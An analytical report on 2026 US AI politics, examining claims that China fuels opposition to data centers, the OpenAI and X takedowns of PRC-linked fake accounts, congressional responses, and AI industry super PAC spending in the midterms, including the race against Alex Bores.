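Such a law would still need Trump's signature and probably Republican votes in the Senate. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election but pointed to the same obstacle. Each party can now block the other's preferred law, and if they deadlock, state laws stay in place.

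The administration has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed an agreement with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

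The accord asks for outside auditors, as the Great American AI Act would have, but it lacks the force of law. It also doesn't affect state law, which only Congress can preempt. Two more state laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, take effect on January 1, the day after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

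## Claims that China is behind opposition to data centers

Build American AI's first messages about China warned that it might win the AI race. In May 2026 the group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, added that the industry's American critics were helping China win. He made the charge in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece about the movement against data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Leamer wrote that China would get to build every center that Americans blocked in Texas or Virginia. He pointed out that Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media were running similar complaints about the centers' power use, and called some opponents' talking points "indistinguishable" from those of Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. He then asked Congress for the law his network had wanted from the start, a national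 framework that would override conflicting state rules.

A long national ban on new data centers could well help China, whatever its supporters' motives, but showing that China prompted them to seek one requires different evidence. Over the next four months, a growing number of politicians, investors and trade groups claimed that China was at least partly behind the push for a ban.

### How the claim spread

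Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, raised the idea that China was behind the opposition to data centers in March, according to the news site Domino Theory. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of the money behind it came from abroad. Gavin Baker, a fund manager, said on the technology podcast All-In that there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* noted that many of the wealthy people promoting the theory had direct or indirect investments in AI.

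Kevin O'Leary, a television personality, made the most specific accusation. He was an investor in Stratos, a planned data center in Utah about twice the area of Manhattan. O'Leary said his staff had looked into internet addresses and found two "cells" in the state working for the Chinese government. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a consulting firm for Democratic candidates, Elevate Strategies. Both denied the accusation. The nonprofit said he had spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions. He later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

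Industry groups had been collecting social media posts they attributed to China, its proxies and friendly countries. The examples in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. Someone in Bangladesh ran "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers, and there was a similar page called "Kansas Life". Pages like these may exist only to make money from clicks. Two other posts drew on American sources, a New York Times story about a data center in Georgia and a prediction by the head of the investment firm BlackRock. The groups admitted they couldn't say how many of the posts came from China.

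### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

Politicians relied most on *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, a report published on May 18, 2026, by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes bitcoin. Its author, Sam Lyman, had been chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and had also worked for Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. He described three channels of foreign influence: state media, a network of American nonprofits funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and wealthy European donors. He used public records, including state media stories, American tax filings, foundations' grant lists and earlier investigations.

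The state media outlets publish their stories under their own names, so the stories are easy to check. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed data centers for a jump in American energy prices, and China Daily ran a similar article the following March. Lyman contrasts this coverage with Beijing's policy of paying up to half the energy costs of China's AI data centers. The contrast is good evidence of a double standard and suggests a motive, but he gives no figures for how many Americans saw the stories. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that Chinese state media seemed much more intent on promoting China's own data centers.

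The section on Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai, is the strongest in Lyman's report. In 2023, The New York Times described the groups he funds as part of a "global web of Chinese propaganda", and CodePink, which has ties to the network, published an article against American data centers in January 2026. But much of the material Lyman quotes from the network is about export controls on chips, and left-wing groups could easily oppose data centers without encouragement from Beijing. Lyman also concludes that an Indian case "judicially identified" Singham's payments there as Chinese government money, but his source is a police charge sheet, which is an accusation and not a court's finding.

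His largest figure is the more than $2 billion that foreign-linked charities gave to American advocacy groups. Masley, who disagrees with the opponents of data centers, examined the figures in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. He found that the money had gone to hundreds of groups working on climate, health and other causes, mostly over about ten years, so much of it predates the fight over data centers. The donors are European. In a narrower count published in April, the American Energy Institute found that 12 groups opposing data centers had received $39 million from foreign donors. Spread evenly over ten years, that comes to $325,000 per group per year for everything the group does. Masley notes that the institute didn't claim any of this money was Chinese, though some news stories about its report gave that impression.

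Lyman also sees signs of coordination in the timing of a bill. In December 2025, more than 230 organizations called for a national moratorium on new data centers, and 107 days later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one. That seems an ordinary amount of time to draft a bill, especially since Sanders had publicly backed the idea in December. According to Masley, the bill would also prohibit exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without comparable AI safeguards. Beijing would presumably strongly oppose this provision, since those countries would include China.

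Lyman himself leaves open whether his three channels formally coordinate.

### The fake accounts that OpenAI and X found

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published on June 10, 2026, provided better evidence of a covert Chinese operation. OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. It could see the users' prompts and the work reports they asked ChatGPT to edit, so it knew more about them than an outside researcher could learn from their posts.

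Users in the group OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, asked it for comments in English and posed as Americans. OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT make comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in a future year. The strips blamed data centers for rising auction prices and showed households paying for the increase. The users took the facts from a real regional newspaper and posted the results on X with links to genuine news stories. The other group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

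OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning it saw no sign that the material had spread much beyond the operation's own accounts. Most of the posts got little or no visible response. The finding is more credible because OpenAI had reasons to exaggerate the threat, since it needs data centers and its president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors. But OpenAI can see only the people who use its products. It had reported earlier that China's covert operations emphasize Chinese open-weight models running on local machines, which it couldn't observe directly.

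On August 27, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which about 200 (0.1 percent) had posted about American AI and energy policy. A politician who says that 200,000 Chinese accounts are attacking data centers is exaggerating by a factor of about a thousand.

That percentage suggests that data centers were a minor subject for the network. It doesn't measure what share of American posts against data centers came from China, because X compared the 200 accounts with other fake accounts, not with everyone discussing the subject. It also leaves out how often each account posted and how many people read the posts. It may also understate the network's effort on the subject, because X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, and DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that some accounts in such networks write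 posts while others exist to like and share them.

Linvill searched a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. A search for one hashtag could easily have missed some of the 200 accounts. But Linvill also recognized posts from OpenAI's June report among X's examples, so the two companies seem to have described the same operation, and their announcements shouldn't count as separate discoveries.

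University of Pennsylvania surveys found that opposition to new local data centers rose by 12 points, to 61 percent, between a first survey in February and March and another in early August. The posts Linvill found appeared before the first survey, so they are a poor explanation for the later rise. X's announcement exposing the posts got 3.2 million views, far more attention than the posts themselves.

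DiResta, who used to analyze such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, says "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". In 2022 she and her colleagues examined six Chinese and Iranian networks that had posted about that year's American elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84 percent got no likes. She thinks X was right to act against the accounts but should have let outside researchers see the data, as Twitter did before Elon Musk bought it. Musk's AI business depends on data centers. Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a technology company with a "vested interest".

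### Letters to the administration and a hearing in Congress

On June 4 Guthrie and two other Republicans sent a letter asking the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against American AI. Guthrie said Americans deserved to know who was "bankrolling the disinformation campaign". TechNet, a technology trade association, welcomed the request. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) found that the reports cited in the letter, including Lyman's, did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Also on June 4, reporters asked President Trump whether he was worried that China was funding the movement. He said he wasn't, adding, "They do things to us, and we do things to them".

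Six days later, Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, responded to OpenAI's report. He said there were "legitimate questions about data centers" and promised to keep investigating China's role. The committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) also states that the posts had received no authentic engagement.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, was less careful in a letter asking the Justice Department for a full investigation (Office of Sen. Cotton, 2026). He wrote that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the ultimate paymaster of Singham's network. Cotton cites Lyman's report, which takes the phrase "ultimate paymaster" from the Indian police charge sheet, so he presented one police force's accusation as a finding by several investigations.

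On July 21, six House Republicans led by Lance Gooden of Texas sent the department a similar request. They asked it to examine whether groups campaigning on AI infrastructure or export controls had hidden foreign money or should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register with the department. The letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) cites OpenAI's report but leaves out its finding that the operation had gone almost unnoticed. According to a Fox News story also cited in the letter, prosecutors had already opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups.

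Lyman testified before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on September 15. According to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026), he said Singham's network had been active in 21 campaigns in 14 states and had contributed to ten moratoriums on data centers, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects. Ten is about 2 percent of the more than 500 moratoriums TNW reported in August, but almost a fifth of the 54 local moratoriums Lyman's own report counted in May. The two counts probably use different definitions. By either count, Lyman linked the network to only a minority of the moratoriums. He told the subcommittee that Americans also had genuine concerns about data centers.

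Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny but wanted Congress to look at the administration's handling of advanced chip exports as well.

Lyman wants Congress to make nonprofits disclose the foreign money they spend on policy campaigns so the public can see who is paying. The same reasoning would apply to Build American AI, most of whose donors are unknown, and to the data center industry's trade association, which runs ads through groups with names like Virginia Connects. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, counted nearly 54 million YouTube views for those ads in five states. A rule limited to foreign money would do little to reveal American donors.

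### What residents object to

Electricity is the most common complaint, and the fake accounts were posting about a real event. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, held the auction shown in their cartoons. Prices reached the highest level the rules allowed, $333.44 per megawatt-day, and PJM still secured less capacity than its reliability target required. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* cites a Goldman Sachs figure that electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in the year to February 2026. There is disagreement over how much of the increase is due to data centers. Developers say they will pay for the power they use, but Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental and science advocacy group, told Moore that some agreements for transmission lines pass costs on to all customers.

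People also object to the cooling systems' water use and noise, and to the land the largest projects need. Both sides cite jobs. Leamer points to more than 5,000 construction workers at a site in Abilene, Texas, while many opponents worry about the jobs that AI will replace once the data centers are running.

Public opinion turned against data centers quickly. Masley cites polls by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, in which voters were evenly split on having a data center nearby in August 2025, but 71 percent were opposed the following May. Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and Lyman cites a Washington Post poll in which support there for building more fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026. Many Virginians have presumably seen a data center for themselves. In the Pennsylvania survey from August, 54 percent of Republicans opposed a data center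 in their community, and Republicans are an unlikely audience for Singham's Marxist nonprofits.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, restricted new projects that month. When Fox News asked him whether China was driving the concerns, he said China was trying to influence the debate but had nothing to do with his decision. He had listened to Texans who lived near the proposed sites.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the accusation is also bad politics. Domino Theory quotes him saying that telling millions of Americans that the Chinese Communist Party paid for their opinions is "not a winning political message". It insults the people whose consent the industry needs. Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, said in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) that Chinese state media was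 probably "riding that wave" of American division rather than starting it, and that calling everything a China security issue weakens the warnings that matter.

Owen (2026) defends the claim in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, and argues that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have "aggressively amplified" American opponents. These actors have certainly tried to do so. Masley accepts that groups tied to Singham may have helped block a data center in one or two places, alongside many angry residents, but suspects they would have opposed the projects anyway.

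### Build American AI's data center campaign

On August 31, four days after X's announcement, Build American AI launched a campaign to defend data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group planned to spend millions of dollars on advertising, local organizing and research, and to expand the campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. OpenAI was planning large data centers in two of the three states, including a $15 billion project in Port Washington, Wisconsin.

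The group does not appear to have used the claim about Chinese influence. Axios summarized its message as building the infrastructure to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. "Lead the world" faintly echoes the race with China, but neither Axios nor Moore reported any suggestion that foreigners were behind the opposition. Build American AI even praised Abbott's policy of making companies pay for what they consume, three days after he told Fox News that the policy had nothing to do with China. These accounts cover the launch, not every later advertisement, so a local ad could still have made the claim.

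Leamer wrote his May article for a conservative publication, whose readers may have liked the accusation, but a Wisconsin homeowner worried about her electricity bill would probably have disliked it. Baker also seems to have changed his approach. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports that in August he published a six-part case for data centers covering water, taxes, jobs, power, the environment and struggling towns. None of the six parts was about China. On the day Build American AI announced its campaign, Trump wrote that communities refusing data centers would end up "backwards and poor", which did not help the group.

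### How People's Daily used Wired's story

People's Daily Online published its article about the influencer campaign on June 10, the same day as OpenAI's report. The article's description of the agency, the $5,000 offers and the "Team USA" script largely matches other accounts of Wired's findings. But it goes well beyond those findings by presenting the campaign as an extension of an official American effort to portray Chinese AI as a threat. According to the article, this effort also includes the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, a congressional hearing on Chinese robots and AI, and the Commerce Department's tests of DeepSeek.

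No published account of Wired's reporting shows that the government directed the influencer posts. People's Daily relies on similarities between the scripts and official statements, much as Lyman relies on similarities between the messages of Chinese state media and American activists. In both cases, the two sides could have reached similar conclusions separately, or one could have borrowed from the other without coordinating.

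A statement can be true even if its sponsor is hidden. The fake accounts that posted AI-generated cartoons about PJM's auction were probably run from China, but the auction did reach its price limit. Chinese law does require companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and Build American AI offered parents money to express worry about this on TikTok. Readers can check both facts without trusting whoever posted them.

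Sponsorship matters much more when a post's only evidence is the speaker's own experience or sincerity. We can't learn about power bills from the complaint of an American who doesn't exist, or about what worries parents from a scripted parent who has "just learned" about the threat from China.

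## What the network told voters in 2026, and the results

Leading the Future told reporters that state AI laws would help China, but it rarely mentioned China in its election ads. News reports quote or describe at least seven of the ads. Judging by those accounts, one mentions China, two mention AI and four mention neither.

Reporters pick the ads that interest them, so these seven may not be typical. But Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat and reported that there, too, the ads AI donors paid for often did not mention AI.

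### One ad about China

The ad that mentioned China supported Chris Gober, a lawyer running in the Republican primary for a House seat in Texas. It called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" and said he supported technology investment to "defeat China". Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, a CNN report from December 2025, notes that the ad did not mention AI directly. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission, the network's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 airing it. Gober won the nomination.

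Gober's ad ran in a Republican primary, where mentioning China was most likely to help, since polls show Republicans care much more than Democrats about leading the world in AI. But American Mission didn't always mention China to Republican voters. Its television ad for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas candidate, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable. On her own website, Steinmann called for cutting regulations to keep the US ahead of China in AI. Jace Yarbrough, another candidate American Mission supported, listed beating China in AI among his priorities. The network was apparently choosing candidates who already agreed with it about China and then advertising their other qualities.

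The network's other arm, Think Big, ran an ad for Democratic voters saying that Ben McAdams of Utah had "fought back against MAGA". The same donors were also paying to praise another candidate as a MAGA warrior.

Koltai found that super PACs in the rival network, Public First, also ran ads for or against Trump depending on the audience. Some of Public First's candidates talked about China too. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat it supported, wanted to use export controls to win the AI race, while Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican, wanted American dominance in AI and uniform national rules.

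Both networks had reason to avoid the subject of AI because voters disliked the industry. Bot Mutiny cites a Data for Progress poll in which about three quarters of likely voters in three Midwestern states said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. A rival super PAC that favors tougher rules commissioned the poll, but the networks' ads suggest that their consultants had reached a similar view.

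MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that NPR found campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on ads mentioning AI data centers. Republicans and Democrats were both using the subject against the industry.

### The attack on Alex Bores

The network's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running in the Democratic primary in Manhattan's 12th Congressional District. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the district is so safely Democratic that the primary would probably decide his successor. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, and the network opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stronger version than the one the governor signed.

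When Leading the Future announced its opposition to Alex Bores in November 2025, its two heads said that laws like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to the network, said Bores was trying to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China", Common Dreams reported.

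The ads made a different case. An early one, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), warned that laws like Bores's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". It stated the network's real objection to Bores but did not mention China. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on its first ad against him in December.

In January it switched to immigration, spending $326,000 on an ad about Bores's work as a data scientist at Palantir. The company has a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. The ad said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE". City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that his time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract but that he denied ever working on it. His campaign wrote to Think Big demanding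 that it stop making the claim.

Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, so a network he supported was attacking Bores for working at his company. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the network, replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not to Think Big. That is true, but the lead super PAC funds both.

A later ad tied Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the former cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022. The ad included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?", according to Wieder in *'I got crushed'*. It presented AI safety as desirable and Bores as the wrong person to provide it. That message is closer to Public First's than to the race argument.

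By June, Think Big was calling Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. During one break in a televised debate, three of the five commercials were about Bores. One was the "bought and sold" ad, and the other two supported him (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*).

Public First did campaign on AI in this race. Its ad called Bores a computer engineer who had seen how dangerous unregulated AI could be and had written a law to hold big technology companies accountable.

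### The $21.3 million and who spent it

The two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, according to Sledge. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million of that, all against him. That leaves about $13 million from Public First, although Stan puts its share at about $15 million. By either figure, Bores had considerably more AI money behind him than against him.

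Leading the Future also used a figure of $21 million, but for spending in support of Bores. In a statement to The New Republic for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, the network said "Anthropic and its allies" had spent that much through five super PACs. This seems to include groups outside Public First, such as You Can Push Back, which the crypto investor Chris Larsen started, and Dream NYC, whose biggest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee. Their spending could bring the pro-Bores total close to $21 million, but it is a stretch to call them all Anthropic's allies.

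The statement also blamed Anthropic's side for starting the spending war, but the dates don't support this. Leading the Future named Bores as its target in November, and Think Big was airing ads in December. Anthropic didn't make its first $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit arm until February.

### Why Bores lost

On June 23 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. There were good reasons to expect Lasher to win without any AI money. Nadler, his former employer, had endorsed him, and he led in a mid-May poll. Fortune (2026) reports that he was the expected winner and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. That is more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

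Some voters may also have disliked Bores's past at Palantir, whether or not Think Big reminded them of it. Voters had two famous alternatives in Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican who became a critic of Trump.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors AI safety rules, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and lost by only a few thousand votes. Bores could present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared, which is useful in a Democratic primary. But Calvin's comparison can't separate the effect of the backlash from the effect of the millions that Public First spent introducing Bores to voters over the same months. The attack ads could also have made Bores better known but lost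 him the few thousand votes he needed to win.

Lasher, who beat the RAISE Act's author for the nomination, also supports regulation. He co-sponsored the act and backs a moratorium on new data centers.

Leading the Future may have cared more about warning other politicians. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed and tracks technology money in elections, told Michigan Public that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that the winning side would use the result to threaten other candidates. If that was the plan, the network was oddly quiet afterward. Asked about the loss, Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

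### The Delaware companies

Viewers could see that Think Big had paid for an ad, but its federal filings do not show who made it. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes the arrangement that led the group to file a complaint in May 2026. Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had reported paying 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

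Both companies were new. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that they registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses. By late October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, Lantern had received $21.3 million and Summit Ridge $17.4 million, for work ranging from ad production to consulting. (Lantern's total matches the two networks' spending on Bores only by coincidence.)

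A super PAC may hire a contractor that hires others. But Campaign Legal Center argues that these companies exist only on paper, and that a committee using such a company must legally name the businesses that do the work. It suspects that those businesses wanted to avoid public association with the AI industry, or with a network that works for both parties. Political consultants usually serve one party and could lose clients if they appeared to help the other.

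The complaint concerns where the money went, which is a separate issue from the dark money problem of where it came from. Leading the Future has defended its practices as legal, and the Federal Election Commission has not ruled on them. The commission needs four commissioners to open a formal investigation or impose a penalty. NOTUS reported in May that it had had fewer than four for more than a year, and that was still the case in late October.

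### A high win rate from backing favorites

By early July, candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of 26 decided primaries, according to CNBC. Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois was the only loser, and two of the network's 28 candidates had not yet faced voters. A spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the network would keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

If a fund backed 26 candidates who each already had a 95 percent chance of winning, about 25 of them would be expected to win even if the fund changed no votes. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Fortune that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, and incumbents usually win. Public First also had a good record. It had backed candidates in 11 races by then and lost only Bores's.

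The network entered some difficult races. In Texas it concentrated on crowded Republican primaries with no incumbent, and Gober and Steinmann both won theirs. But in the district around Lubbock, it stayed out of the first round and spent about $579,000 on Tom Sell only after he had taken 40 percent of the vote, more than double any rival's share. In Montana, a Republican who lost a House primary by 30 points told Wieder that he could not compete with the $877,000 the network's super PAC spent on his opponent. Money may well matter in a race like that, where few other groups are advertising, but the 30-point margin suggests that the winner had other advantages too.

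Leading the Future modeled itself on the crypto fund Fairshake, whose spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The races it lost were among its most expensive, so its record looks much better when measured by races won than by money spent on winners.

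### The general election

Leading the Future had plenty of money for the general election but mostly kept out of close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By then the network had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31 percent of it on the one competitive race it had entered, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Public First had spent nothing on the general election until a few days earlier.

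The network's biggest general election loss was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. According to Stan, who cites Wired, the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so this one loss accounted for nearly half of the money.

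White similarly concluded that AI and crypto super PACs, taken together, won the races they were certain to win, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Public First, a rival network, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own Republicans did badly too. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races in which most Republicans backed by either network lost.

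Those losses suggest party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. If voters had chosen mainly on AI regulation, Republicans backed by Public First should have done clearly better than those backed by Leading the Future. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the Democratic victory to a rejection of Trump's agenda, the Iran war and rising costs. Vice President JD Vance also blamed the war (Quarshie, 2026, *Vance blames GOP midterm loss on Iran war*).

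Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those measures are the election's clearest evidence of voters' views on AI, because people were voting on data centers rather than on candidates with party labels. But they were judging construction near their homes, not whether Congress should override state safety laws.

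### China as an election message

The network hardly used the China message, so the election did not test it. Gober won after an ad that mentioned China, but the same ad called him a Trump conservative in a Republican primary, and he might have won on that alone. Graham's loss is also weak evidence of the message's effect, since Republicans were losing across the country for other reasons.

The network's choice of ads is more informative than the results. Its consultants had more than $8 million to persuade Manhattan Democrats and already had the argument that Bores's law would help China. But their ads were mostly about ICE, Bankman-Fried and corporate money, presumably because they thought these subjects would turn more voters against him.

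Yet that same spring, Build American AI was paying influencers to bring the China message to left-leaning audiences. The two efforts had different goals. Think Big had to change votes by June 23, and an accusation about deportations could do that quickly. Build American AI didn't have to defeat a candidate, and a mother's TikTok remark about China could still make a national AI law sound more urgent when Congress took one up. The two groups may also simply have guessed differently about what would persuade Democrats.
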